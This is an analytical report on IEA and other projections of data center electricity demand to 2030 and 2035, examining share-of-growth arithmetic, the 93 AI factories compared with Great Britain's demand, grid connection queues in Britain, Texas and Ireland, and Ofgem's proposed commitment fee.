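The IEA's other cases have changed more than its central one. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reported that the highest case for 2035 in *Energy and AI* was 45% above the Base Case. In April 2026, the highest case was 37% above, at 1,637 TWh. The IEA still says that growth after 2030 could be faster than it expects, because the shortages will ease and AI is improving quickly, and that an even higher case is possible. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects 2,354 TWh for 2035, almost twice the IEA's central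 figure.

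## Data centers' share of world demand and of its growth

The IEA projects that data centers will account for about 3% of the world's electricity use in 2030, about 9% of the growth in world use between 2025 and 2030, and about half of the growth in U.S. use. These shares are easy to confuse, and citing only one can make data centers look minor or dominant.

### The share of all electricity used

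*Electricity 2026* projects that world electricity use will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7% of the total. The November projection of 1,000 TWh would be 3.0% of the 2030 total, and the April projection of 945 TWh would be 2.8%. The IEA's own figure for the 2030 share, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, is "around 3%".

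Some IEA pages, including *Artificial intelligence*, give data centers' share of world electricity demand in 2025 as 1.5%. That figure fits 2024 better, when data centers used 415 TWh. Data centers' consumption doubles from 2025 to 2030, but their share rises by only about 65% to 75% because other electricity use grows too. Comparing 1.5% with the 3% projected for 2030 therefore overstates the increase in share.

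The world totals come from a market forecast and the 1,000 TWh from a scenario, so they are not strictly comparable, but this makes little difference. By mid-2026 the IEA had raised its estimate of world use in 2025 by 400 TWh, to 28,600 TWh, which lowers data centers' share only from 1.72% to 1.70%. The agency now expects world use of 30,700 TWh in 2027. If use then grew by 3.6% a year, it would reach about 34,100 TWh in 2030, and data centers' 1,000 TWh would be 2.9% of that.

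An error in the data center figure would matter more. If data centers used 1,300 TWh in 2030, their share would be 3.9%.

In the IEA's central scenario, the Base Case, data centers' share of world electricity demand almost stops rising after 2030. According to the IIR, world demand grows by almost 1,000 TWh a year to 2035 in the 2025 Outlook's Stated Policies Scenario, which would bring the total to about 38,600 TWh. The Base Case figure for data centers, 1,193 TWh, would be 3.1% of that total. PV Tech reported that the share reached about 4.4% in 2035 in the highest case of the April 2025 report. The IEA's high case published a year later was lower and works out to 4.2%, while BloombergNEF's projection works out to about 6%.

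### The share of growth

World electricity use is projected to grow by 5,400 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Data centers account for 460 TWh (8.5%) of that growth if their use reaches 945 TWh in 2030, and 515 TWh (9.5%) if it reaches 1,000 TWh. In April, the IEA (2026) described the share as "slightly less than 10%".

A small user can supply a much larger share of growth if it grows quickly:

**share of growth = share of use at the start × (growth rate of data centers ÷ growth rate of all use)**

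Data centers start at 1.7% of world electricity use. In the November projection, their consumption grows by 106% over the five years to 2030, about 5.5 times the 19% growth in total use. They therefore account for about 5.5 times 1.7%, or a little over 9%, of the growth in world electricity use.

Data centers already accounted for about this share of demand growth in 2025. World demand grew by 3% that year, or roughly 820 TWh, and data centers added 69 TWh, about 8% of the increase. The projection therefore has data centers growing alongside fast-growing world demand without becoming the main cause of its growth. If their consumption stayed at the 2025 level until 2030 and nothing else changed, world demand would grow by about 3.3% a year instead of 3.6%.

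Over the ten years to 2035, data centers account for a smaller share of demand growth, which the IIR puts at less than 10%. In the Base Case, they add 708 TWh from 2025 to 2035, about 7% of a worldwide increase of 10,000 TWh. Most of the 708 TWh comes before 2030, and data centers account for only about 5% of growth in the following five years. These percentages use world totals from the 2025 Outlook, but they should be close for the 2026 edition because the main scenarios changed little. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* projects that world electricity use will nearly double by 2050, which also implies growth of roughly 1,000 TWh a year.

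### How data centers rank against other sources of growth

Industrial motors, air conditioning and electric vehicles will each add more to world electricity demand by 2030 than data centers, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (April 2025). That ranking probably still holds, because the agency has barely changed its data center projection since then and the oil shock has given governments more reason to promote electric vehicles.

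According to the IIR, industry accounts for 30% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2035, closely followed by appliances and cooling. Industry adds about 3,000 TWh, more than four times what data centers add.

Any such ranking depends on how analysts group the uses. "Industry" covers steel mills, chemical plants, food factories and much else, and "appliances and cooling" combines refrigerators with air conditioners. Data centers would rank higher on a list that separated steel from chemicals, and they wouldn't have their own entry on one that counted them with offices, shops and hospitals under "services".

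Evans reports that, in the November Outlook, cooling accounts for 40% of the rise in the world's useful energy over the next decade. Useful energy is the heat, cold, light or motion that people get from the energy they buy. A typical air conditioner removes about three units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses, so cooling's share of the growth in electricity demand must be considerably smaller than 40%.

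Electricity use for air conditioning also depends more on the weather than data center use does. India's electricity demand grew by only 1.6% in 2025, when an early monsoon kept temperatures down, and the IEA expects 7% growth in 2026. The forecasts imply that India used about 1,570 TWh in 2025, so the difference between the two growth rates is about 85 TWh, more than all the world's data centers added that year. Not all of the rebound is due to weather, but a cool summer in one large country can offset a year of data center growth in the world total.

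### Which countries the growth comes from

The United States accounted for 45% of data center electricity use in 2024, China for 25% and Europe for 15%. The United States and China together account for almost 80% of the growth to 2030, according to PV Tech's report on the April 2025 study. In the IEA's April 2026 figures, those two countries and Europe account for 88% of the growth.

The United States uses somewhat more than 4,000 TWh of electricity a year. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that this will grow by nearly 2% a year through 2030, with data centers responsible for around half of the increase. That implies total US growth of roughly 400 TWh, with about 200 TWh from data centers, a little under half of what data centers add worldwide. That leaves about a third of the worldwide increase for China, or some 150 to 170 TWh.

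| Region | Share of data center use, 2024 | Share of data center growth to 2030 | Data centers' share of the region's own demand growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | A little under half | About half |
| China | 25% | About a third | About 6% |
| Europe | 15% | Under a tenth | Probably 10% to 15% |
| Rest of the world | 15% | About an eighth | More than half in Japan, up to a fifth in Malaysia |

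The growth figures for China and Europe are rough because they combine data from reports a year apart, but the contrast between the United States and China is too large for that to matter. The two countries add similar amounts of data center demand, but in China it is a small part of total growth because other demand is growing too. China's yearly consumption rises by about 2,600 TWh by 2030, which is as much as the European Union uses today and at least five times what data centers add worldwide.

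China accounted for 58% of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. That comes to about 475 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centers used that year.

India's demand grows by more than 570 TWh by 2030, which also exceeds the worldwide increase from data centers. Down To Earth reports that industry accounts for about a third of India's growth, air conditioning for more than a fifth, and farming and transport together for about another fifth. Air conditioning in India therefore adds at least 115 TWh, a quarter of what data centers add worldwide.

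Electricity use in advanced economies hardly grew for 15 years because factories closed or moved abroad and lights and appliances became more efficient, so even a modest new source of demand makes up a large share of growth. Data centers account for more than 20% of demand growth in advanced economies to 2030 and around 5% in emerging and developing ones, according to the IEA. These figures are consistent with data centers' share of world growth. Emerging economies account for nearly 80% of all growth, and 5% of that is about 4 percentage points. Advanced economies account for the other 20%, and a little over a fifth of that is another 4 points or so, for a total of between 8% and 9%.

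In the United States, data centers already accounted for around 50% of growth in electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. By 2030 the country will use more electricity for data centers than for making aluminum, steel, cement, chemicals and all other energy-intensive goods combined.

Data centers can account for a large share of growth in electricity demand simply because total growth is small. If data centers in a country add 12 TWh while all other use falls by 2 TWh, total demand grows by 10 TWh and data centers account for 120% of the growth, even if they use only a few percent of the country's electricity. This effect probably explains much of Japan's figure of more than half. In Malaysia, where other demand is rising quickly, data centers account for at most a fifth of the growth, even though their expansion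 is large for the size of the country.

### Whether 3% is small

People who think the concern about data centers is exaggerated often cite the 3%. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Data centers will use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030.
2. Industry, cooling and electric vehicles will add more to demand.
3. A use of electricity matters in proportion to its share of world demand.
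4. Data centers therefore matter little.

The IEA's projections support the first two steps of the argument. Even its highest case for 2030, 1,008 TWh, is 3% of world demand. The agency itself makes a limited version of the argument. It studied the share prices of energy companies since the launch of ChatGPT and found no sign that investors expect AI to lift the energy sector in general. Its explanation is that AI's demand is "simply too small in the context of the energy sector as a whole".

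The claim that data centers matter only in proportion to their share of world demand is much weaker. The same study of share prices found that makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, and some nuclear companies, had become more closely tied to AI. Data centers are large customers of these companies, even though they account for a small part of the energy sector's sales.

A bigger problem for the argument is that there is no world grid, so a utility in Virginia cannot use surplus power from Norway. Data centers use 20% to 30% of the electricity in some of the states and metropolitan areas where they cluster, according to the IEA. The agency defines a cluster as a group of sites with at least 500 MW of design capacity within a radius of 100 km. About 60% of the world's data center capacity is in clusters today. That share will rise to over 65% when the sites under construction open,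 and to more than 70% if developers also build everything they have announced.

If data centers' consumption doubled everywhere in five years and all other use stayed the same, world demand would rise by 1.7%. In a region where data centers already use 25% of the electricity, demand would rise by 25%, or about 4.6% a year. The local utility may have had almost no growth in demand since 2010. Some local grids also face requests from new projects for more power than their entire peak demand.

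Data centers run day and night, as critics of the 3% argument point out, so they always add to peak demand and need power on windless nights. But a constant load adds less to the peak, for each terawatt-hour it uses, than a load concentrated in a few hours, so the point helps the critics' case less than they tend to assume. India's peak was around 250 GW in 2024, about 1.4 times its average draw of about 180 GW. A perfectly steady user with 3% of India's consumption would therefore account for only about 2% of its peak. Air conditioners account for a larger share of the peak than of consumption, because most of them run at the same time on the hottest days.

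Steady demand can lower electricity prices in places with spare power stations and lines, because it spreads their fixed costs over more sales. But demand from AI sites is not always steady, because their chips work in step. The IEA cites swings of tens of megawatts, around half of a site's rated capacity, in less than a second. These swings can disturb the voltage on the local grid unless batteries or other equipment smooth them.

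The 3% figure is the right one for global questions, such as how much more fuel power stations will burn or why electricity demand is growing so fast. It is also a fair guide to most countries, since 60% of the world's people live in countries that together have only 9% of data center capacity. It is nearly useless to an American grid planner, because without new data centers, demand growth in the United States would fall from nearly 2% a year to about 1%, and in the largest clusters it might disappear.

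## The 93 AI factories and the comparison with Great Britain

The November Outlook counts 93 "AI factories" with about 50 GW of capacity, most of which probably has not been built yet. Some reporters have compared them to adding another Great Britain to the grid. The comparison is roughly right for peak demand, but it is right for annual electricity use only if the sites run at about 60% to 70% of their capacity.

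### What makes a data center an AI factory

The IEA uses the term "AI factory" for a new generation of data centers designed and optimized specifically for AI. An older building filled with AI chips is an AI-focused data center but not an AI factory. Very few existing sites met the stricter definition in April 2026.

AI factories use much more power in a given space than older data centers. In 2020, a rack of Nvidia's Ampere design held 32 chips of 400 watts each and needed about 13 kilowatts. A rack of its current Blackwell design holds 72 chips of 1,000 watts each and needs 130 kilowatts, including the processors and network equipment that support the chips. Nvidia has announced a design, Rubin, that will need 600 kilowatts per rack. Racks like these produce so much heat that operators increasingly cool them with liquid, which carries far more heat than air.

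They also need different wiring. The IEA expects designers to move from the usual 400 volts to 800 volts or more. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power. Cable losses are proportional to the square of the current, so a cable with a quarter of the copper loses no more energy than before.

AI factories also draw power less steadily because their chips work in step, and this lowers their utilization. A site that spent half its time at full power and half at 50% would have a utilization of 75%, even if its chips never stopped working. Capacitors can smooth swings that last milliseconds, and batteries can smooth longer ones.

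### Tracking construction by satellite

Companies announce more data centers than they build, and satellite images let outsiders check which ones exist. Repeated images of a site can show builders clearing land, laying foundations, putting up roofs and installing cooling units. The IEA measures the floor space of completed buildings and uses it to estimate the site's capacity.

Suppose a company announces a 1.2 GW campus with six identical halls. If the images show two complete halls, a third without a roof, and bare ground where the other three should be, the estimate is 400 MW, because only complete halls count.

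The conversion from floor space to power is the weakest step. A hall with 1,000 racks would need about 13 MW for its computing equipment with Nvidia's 2020 design, 130 MW with the current one and 600 MW with Rubin, but its roof could look the same in all three cases. An analyst who can count the cooling units outside the building and identify their size can also estimate how much power it can support, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

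Images of a roof do not show how many chips are inside or how much power they draw. The IEA points out that operators fill their halls with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. A finished hall may also not be connected to the grid yet. The satellite estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on a site's power use than to a measurement of it.

Capacity estimated by satellite also differs from the installed capacity in the agency's demand model, which leaves out empty racks. A newly opened campus could be counted as 400 MW by the satellite method and 50 MW in the model.

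### The tripling in 18 months

In April 2026 the IEA reported that AI factories had "more than tripled in capacity in the past 18 months". The finding comes from a study of 21 US sites with planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW. By early 2026 the finished buildings at these sites had an estimated capacity of just over 6 GW, up from about 2 GW 18 months earlier. That is an average of about 290 MW per site, less than half the planned capacity of the smallest site.

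The tripling is good evidence that companies are building these projects, but it is a poor measure of how fast overall AI capacity is growing. The 21 sites were large projects already under construction, and capacity at such projects nearly always rises quickly from a low base. Tripling in 18 months means slightly more than doubling in a year, while electricity use at all AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025. Part of the gap comes from the choice of sites, and part probably from finished halls that did not yet have all their servers.

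The IEA estimates that each of the 21 sites will use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households once complete. That is one household per kilowatt of capacity, which is too many if the households are American, because an average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts. A 600 MW site would match 500,000 American homes if it ran at full power all year and 300,000 at 60% utilization.

Nineteen of the 21 sites are within 65 km of the center of a city with at least 100,000 people. At average American rates of consumption, a city of 100,000 draws about 140 MW, including its shops, offices and factories. The smallest site in the study would draw 360 MW at 60% utilization, about two and a half times as much.

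### What the 93 sites include

*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes the 50 GW as "projected capacity", so the figure includes unfinished buildings. Press reports on the Outlook do not give the minimum size for a site to count. However, 50 GW across 93 sites averages about 540 MW, which is below the smallest site in the April study, so the November count must include smaller sites than that study did.

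The limit is lower still if all 21 American sites are among the 93. One of them has a planned capacity of 5 GW and the other 20 have at least 600 MW each, for a total of at least 17 GW. The remaining 72 sites would then have at most 33 GW between them, an average of about 460 MW, so the threshold could not be higher than that. A threshold of 100 or 200 MW would fit the numbers equally well.

The share of the 50 GW that operates today is also uncertain. If the American sites kept growing at the same pace after early 2026, their finished buildings would have reached about 11 GW by November, roughly a fifth of the total. Counting smaller American sites and sites in other countries would raise that share, while excluding halls without servers would lower it.

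At the same pace, capacity would reach 50 GW in late 2028. Builders might manage that, but manufacturers probably could not supply enough servers. The sites would add about 26 GW in the final 12 months, which would require roughly 22 GW of computing equipment. In the agency's central projection, the whole world adds only about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. Finishing the sites by the end of 2030 looks more realistic, since it would mean adding an average of about 9 GW a year from early 2026.

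### Where the sites are and who owns them

The United States probably has more of this capacity than any other country. The 21 sites in the April study would alone account for at least a third of the 50 GW. The IEA estimates that the country has about half of the world's data center capacity and half of the announced additions.

Some of the other sites may be in the Middle East, where developers have proposed almost 10 GW of data centers. The gigawatt-scale projects among them would have about ten times the capacity of all the region's existing data centers. However, most projects of this size worldwide are at a very early stage, and a single cancellation can change a country's outlook.

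China's AI factories are harder to count. In 2025 it registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each. A 10,000-chip cluster using Nvidia's current racks would need only about 18 MW for computing, far less than an average AI factory. Some of the 42 are no doubt much larger than the minimum, but the number of clusters alone is a poor guide to how many AI factories China has.

Major technology companies announced the large American projects. Newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, also run data centers for AI and may own some of the 93. The IEA notes that AI factories have different business models, and a site's owner is not always the company that trains or runs AI models there. The Outlook's coverage does not break the sites down by owner, so it is unclear how much of the 50 GW depends on a few companies' plans.

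### The average site and Colossus 2

An average AI factory of 540 MW would use about 2.8 TWh a year at 60% utilization, as much as 270,000 American homes use. It could power about 250,000 of Nvidia's current AI chips. Many sites must be well below this average, because a few are several gigawatts.

The research group Epoch AI keeps its own list of large AI data centers, which also relies on satellite images. The largest one operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 946 MW in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

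IT power covers only the servers, storage and network equipment. Multiplying it by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives the total power, which includes cooling and electrical losses.

Colossus 2 would need about 1,040 to 1,140 MW in total at a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, the range that the best large sites achieve. Its peak draw is probably somewhat higher, because PUE is usually an annual average and cooling systems use the most power on hot afternoons.

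If the 50 GW refers to total site power, Colossus 2 is about twice the size of the average AI factory. If it refers to IT power, Colossus 2 is about 1.8 times the average, and the 93 sites would need 55 to 60 GW of total site power. Developers use both measures in their announcements, so anyone adding them up has to convert the figures to a single measure first.

On either reading, the plans are ambitious. The average site on the IEA's list would be about half the size of the largest one operating in September, and the 5 GW project would be more than four times as large as Colossus 2. The IEA's list is not fully independent of Epoch AI's, because the IEA cites Epoch AI as its source for the gigawatt-scale projects in the Middle East.

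### Peak demand in Great Britain

Eastmoney reported the most careful version of the comparison with Britain, that the sites would together need 50 GW, roughly the United Kingdom's peak demand. Based on the IET figures, the peak is about 45 GW, so the AI factories' capacity is about 11% higher. The United Kingdom also includes Northern Ireland, but that accounts for only a few percent of UK electricity use.

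Running all 93 AI factories at full load would need enough power stations and lines to supply Britain on the winter evening when demand is highest.

British customers together draw about 45 GW at peak, but the AI factories would reach 50 GW only if all of them were full of servers and running at their limit at once, which is very unlikely. They are also on many separate grids, so no single operator has to meet 50 GW of demand.

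### Electricity use over a year

Running at full capacity all year, 50 GW of data centers would use 438 TWh. Great Britain uses roughly 260 to 310 TWh a year. The lower figure is what customers use, and the higher one adds grid losses and the energy industry's own consumption.

| Utilization of the 93 sites | Electricity used in a year | Share of Great Britain's yearly use |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (average for all data centers) | 210 TWh | 68% to 81% |
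| 60% | 263 TWh | 85% to 101% |
| 80% | 350 TWh | 113% to 135% |
| 100% | 438 TWh | 141% to 168% |

The sites would match Britain's yearly electricity use if they ran at 59% to 71% utilization. That is higher than the 52% average for large technology companies' data centers in 2025, but it is plausible for AI factories because their owners have a strong reason to keep expensive chips busy. British demand averages about 30 to 35 GW, or two thirds to four fifths of its peak.

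The figure for 100% utilization, 438 TWh, is hard to reconcile with the IEA's April projection that all AI-focused data centers would use 465 TWh in 2030. It would leave only 27 TWh for every other AI-focused site in the world, although AI-focused sites already used about 140 to 155 TWh in 2025. At 60% utilization, the 93 sites would use a little over half of the 465 TWh, or about a quarter of the 1,000 TWh that the November Outlook projects for all data centers.

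### "Another Great Britain"

*Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to "adding the equivalent of another Great Britain to the grid" and says the 93 sites "could consume 50GW of electricity". The 50 GW figure is the sites' capacity, but "could consume" presents it as expected consumption. Readers cannot work out the sites' annual electricity use from capacity alone, because it also depends on utilization. At 60% utilization, the sites would draw an average of 30 GW.

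Both Udinmwen and Morales also link Great Britain to a doubling of AI data centers' power demand by 2030. The projected doubling is for all data centers, including conventional ones, while use at AI-focused sites is projected to at least triple. Growth from 485 to 1,000 TWh a year would add 515 TWh, which is between 1.7 and 2 times Great Britain's yearly use. The headlines' comparison with one Great Britain fits only the capacity of the 93 AI factories, not this growth in energy use.

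The word "adding" is also too strong for those sites, because some already operate and their consumption is part of today's demand. If about 11 GW of the 50 GW was complete by November, about 39 GW was still to come, which is somewhat less than Britain's peak demand.

For a local grid, the size of each site matters more than the total. The average AI factory has a capacity equal to about 1.2% of Britain's peak demand, and the 5 GW American project has about 11% at a single site.

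## Planned projects that exceed local peak demand

According to Eastmoney's report on the November Outlook, planned projects in some of the main growth markets for data centers would need more power than today's peak demand if developers built all of them. Asianet Newsable says plans in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grid can now support, but not all of the projects will go ahead.

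ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, reported requests from large users for more than 220 GW in late 2025, about 70% of it for data centers. The data center requests alone were nearly twice ERCOT's record peak of about 85 GW, set in August 2023. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, reported about 47 GW of data center projects under some form of agreement in September 2025, while its part of the grid peaks at roughly 25 GW.

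Denmark and Finland have small grids, so a few large projects can exceed their peak demand. Denmark's peak is about 7 GW, roughly the demand of 13 sites the size of the average AI factory. Finland's is about 15 GW, or roughly 28 such sites.

Planned capacity as a share of peak demand shows the most that data centers could add to the peak. The notes to the IEA's *Data centre capacity as a share of peak demand by selected country* describe such ratios as an "upper-bound indicator", partly because some sites can cut their use or run their own generators when the grid is short of power.

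### From inquiry to operation

A data center project passes through five stages, and people use the word "planned" for any of the first four.

1. Inquiry: a developer asks the grid company whether a site could get power. Neither side commits to anything.
2. Connection request: the developer applies formally and usually pays for a study of the lines and substations the site would need.
3. Signed agreement: the developer accepts the grid company's offer, which reserves a certain amount of capacity from a certain date.
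4. Construction: the developer puts up the buildings while the grid company builds the connection.
5. Operation: the site receives power, and its operator fills the halls with servers over months or years.

A connection queue normally covers the stages from request to construction, but grid companies start counting at different points. ERCOT's total includes projects that have not submitted studies. Dominion starts counting when a letter authorizes engineering work, and the British total covers only projects with contracts. Capacity in the British queue is therefore further along, at least on paper, than in the Texas queue.

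Fermi America wants to build a 17 GW data center in Amarillo, Texas, the largest planned anywhere. It would need a fifth as much power as Texas's record peak demand and 18 times as much as the computing equipment at Colossus 2. In April 2026, soon after the company raised $746 million on the stock market, Energy Central reported that the project had no tenant or buildings and that the company had just lost its chief executive.

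### Why queues contain more than developers will build

A developer that needs one site often applies for several, because any of them might fail to get land, planning permission or power. Suppose a company wants one 300 MW data center and applies in five places. Its applications add 1,500 MW to the queues, but it will build at most 300 MW. If the five places are in different states or countries, each grid company sees one credible project and can't tell that the other four exist.

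Other applicants never intend to run a data center. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation document from Great Britain's energy regulator, describes five kinds of developer in the British queue. Large technology companies and colocation providers build data centers to use or rent out. Energy and infrastructure companies try to develop sites jointly with them. "Powered land" developers secure land, planning permission and a grid connection, then sell the package. Independent landowners do much the same with land they already own.

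Land becomes far more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection, so a seller with ten sites may need to sell only one or two to make a good return. Ofgem describes a place in the connection queue as an option to build with no obligation, and that option has been cheap. Each extra request also makes grid capacity scarcer, which raises the value of holding it and attracts more requests.

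Developers that do build request enough power for the busiest hour of the completed campus. They have little reason to ask for less, since a later increase could mean another long wait. Utilization would therefore be lower than the IEA's average of 48% if measured against the power they request.

### The British queue

Between November 2024 and June 2025, the contracted demand waiting for a connection in Great Britain rose from 41 GW to 125 GW. Data centers account for about 73 GW of this, which is 1.6 times Britain's peak demand of 45 GW and well above the 50 GW that IET reported. Most of the rest is for hydrogen production, industry and transport.

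Ofgem counts about 315 data center projects, and the large ones dominate.

| Size of project | Number of projects | Total capacity | Share of data center queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 MW | 11 | 0.1 GW | 0.1% |
| 10 to 50 MW | 47 | 1.4 GW | 1.9% |
| 50 to 100 MW | 51 | 3.5 GW | 4.8% |
| 100 to 500 MW | 166 | 36.6 GW | 50.2% |
| 500 MW and over | 40 | 31.4 GW | 43.0% |

The 40 largest projects average 785 MW. If ten of them dropped out, the queue would shrink by almost 8 GW, about four times Britain's current data center capacity. The total can therefore change quickly with little change in actual construction.

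Some of the 73 GW was originally requested for batteries. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers switched at least 9 GW of battery requests in the queue for the high-voltage transmission network to data centers. A change of this size in 15 months suggests that many developers were holding a grid connection and looking for its most profitable use, though a few may have found a customer for a data center.

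The cost of building every project in the queue is another reason for doubt. At Ofgem's average of £9.5 million per megawatt, it would be £693 billion, or about 23% of a year's British economic output. That is more than the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were expected to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, also calls the queue "significantly inflated" in *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026).

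Britain now has about 2 GW of data centers connected to the grid, according to government and grid operator figures collected in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026), a newsletter for construction contractors. The queue of projects waiting to connect is about 36 times as large. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, forecasts 8.7 GW of connected data centers in 2036 and thinks the pipeline "is likely to significantly overstate peak data centre demand". Its forecast implies that 6.7 GW will open in 11 years, or 9% of the queue.

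Data centers also use much less power than their connections allow. British data centers took 4.5 TWh from the grid in 2024, an average draw of about 0.5 GW, or roughly a quarter of the 2 GW connected a year later. NESO expects them to use 23.5 TWh in 2036, an average draw equal to 31% of the capacity it forecasts. If these ratios held for the whole queue, its 73 GW of connections would draw around 20 GW on average.

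Anthony at GridteamAI argues that expensive electricity is the best single explanation for how little Britain has built. Very large business users in the UK paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour in late 2025, about twice the median of the 14 European countries that reported prices and three and a half times the French price. High prices probably put off some operators, but they cannot explain the queue, which developers joined while prices were high. The low cost of waiting is a better explanation for the queue.

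### How the proposed fee would work

Ofgem proposes a "commitment fee" for data centers of 40 MW and above. A developer would have to provide security for the whole fee when it accepts a connection offer. It would get the security back when the site receives power, and would lose it if the project ended or failed to meet the rules. The fee is a share of average building costs:

**fee = capacity requested × £9.5 million per MW × a percentage between 2.5% and 7.5%**

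That comes to £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, so a 100 MW project would have to put up about £24 million to £71 million. The 40 MW threshold would exclude very little of the queue's capacity, because projects under 50 MW make up only 2% of it.

The fee would raise the chance of a sale needed to make holding a place in the queue worthwhile. Suppose a landowner can hold a 100 MW place for £200,000 and has a 5% chance of selling the site for an extra £20 million. The average gain is £1 million, which is more than the place costs, so joining the queue is worthwhile. With the lowest proposed fee, the landowner would also have a 95% chance of losing £24 million. Joining would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a sale were above about 54%, or 78% with the highest fee.

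If a project goes ahead, the fee costs its owner the return the money could have earned in the meantime. Ofgem modeled a 100 MW data center that earns 14.7% a year without the fee. The return falls to 14.5% with the lowest fee and a 2029 connection, and to 13.0% with the highest fee and a 2035 connection.

Ofgem concludes that the fee would not materially affect viable projects. That seems right for the early connection date but less so for the late one. In the model for a 2035 connection, the highest fee cuts the project's net present value, its future profit in today's money, by about a third, from £127 million to £84 million. The developers who wait longest would pay most, even where the grid company causes the delay. Ofgem responds that the calculation assumes a cash deposit, the most expensive form of security, and that waits should shorten as weak projects leave the queue.

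The fee may not deter enough applicants. Customers connecting to the transmission network generally already have to provide security for the full cost of their connection when they accept an offer or soon after. In a sample of 19 data center projects, Ofgem found that this security averaged 11.2% of building costs, with a median of 7.9%. Both figures are above the top of the proposed fee range, yet the queue still grew to 73 GW.

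Ofgem is also considering a separate change that would lower this existing security to about 0.2% of building costs on average. With both reforms, a typical project in the sample might have to put up less money than it does today. The fee could still be better at deterring speculators, because it would be the same per megawatt everywhere. The existing security depends on how much work a connection needs, so speculators can look for sites where it is low. For one project, it was 0.9% of building costs.

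Besides paying the fee, developers would have to meet milestones showing that they have a credible customer, have ordered the electrical equipment that takes longest to arrive, and have the money and skills to finish. Those that fail could lose their place. These checks may identify speculative projects better than the fee does, since a landowner with a rich backer can post security but would find it hard to fake a customer.

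Both measures would apply to projects already in the queue. Of 120 responses to Ofgem's earlier call for views, 76 supported a fee and 14 opposed one, though more respondents preferred a fee that changes as the project advances than a fixed one. Ofgem chose a fixed fee mainly because it is simple to run and puts the most pressure on speculative projects at the start. It compared its proposed range with far lower charges of €40,000 per megawatt in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and $70,000 in Georgia, but most of these are too new to show what level works. The consultation closed in September 2026, and the fee was still a proposal in late November.

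### Ireland, where the data centers were built

In Ireland, a large share of planned projects did get built. Data centers used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. Their 2024 use was about 7 TWh, more than that of all the homes in Irish towns and cities. It was also well above the official figure for data centers in the United Kingdom, which has more than ten times as many people.

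Irish data centers drew an average of only about 0.8 GW in 2024, less than the computing equipment alone at Colossus 2 can draw. They caused difficulty because Ireland's grid is small and most of the sites are around Dublin, where the lines and substations were running out of capacity.

In November 2021 the Irish energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid companies to judge each new data center by whether it was in a constrained area, could generate its own power, and could reduce its use when supplies were tight. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that new data centers in the Dublin area were unlikely to get connections before 2028.

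Despite the restrictions, data center consumption rose roughly 75%, from about 4 TWh in 2021 to 7 TWh in 2024, because existing sites were still filling up and developers with earlier agreements kept building. The limit on new connections therefore took years to affect demand, and a grid company that waits until its network is full before limiting connections will have to supply several more years of growth.

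The regulator replaced the 2021 approach in December 2025 with a new policy that again gives data centers a way to connect to the grid. A new data center must now provide generation or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match the power it requests. Within about six years, it must also meet at least 80% of its yearly use with electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland. Having to finance generation or batteries is likely to deter speculators who only want to resell land.

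### Do long queues mean shortages?

Many people predict shortages directly from the size of a queue of power requests. They reason that developers have asked for more power than the grid's peak demand, that the sites will be built and will draw the power requested, and that power stations and lines cannot grow fast enough to keep up.

Developers have asked for this much power, at least in Britain and Texas, but it is less certain that they will build most of these projects. Two thirds of Britain's queue for new demand joined between November 2024 and June 2025, too recently to give a meaningful completion rate. The closest long record is for American power stations and batteries. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about 13% of the capacity that applied for a grid connection between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024. That is close to the 9% implied by NESO's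 forecast for British data centers, although the 9% is a prediction and power stations are a different kind of business.

The world supply of servers leads to the same conclusion. In the IEA's Base Case, the world adds 112 GW of installed data center capacity between 2025 and 2030. The British queue equals about two thirds of that, and the data centers in the Texas queue total more than 112 GW. Some of these projects are planned for the 2030s, but Britain has less than 2% of the world's capacity now and will not receive most of the next 112 GW. Projects in different countries' queues are partly competing for the same chips.

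The assumption about how much power each site draws is also too high, but the share of projects that get completed matters much more. If developers built all 73 GW and ran it at the IEA's average utilization of 48%, the sites would still use about 307 TWh a year, roughly as much as Great Britain uses today.

Shortages could still occur even if few of the planned data centers are built. A tenth of those in the Texas queue would add about 15 GW of capacity, or 18% of the state's record peak. NESO forecasts that data centers' average draw in Britain will rise by about 2 GW between 2026 and 2036. That is less than 5% of today's peak, and the country could probably manage it if the sites were well spread out. Ireland's data centers drew less than that in total, but they overloaded the grid around one city.

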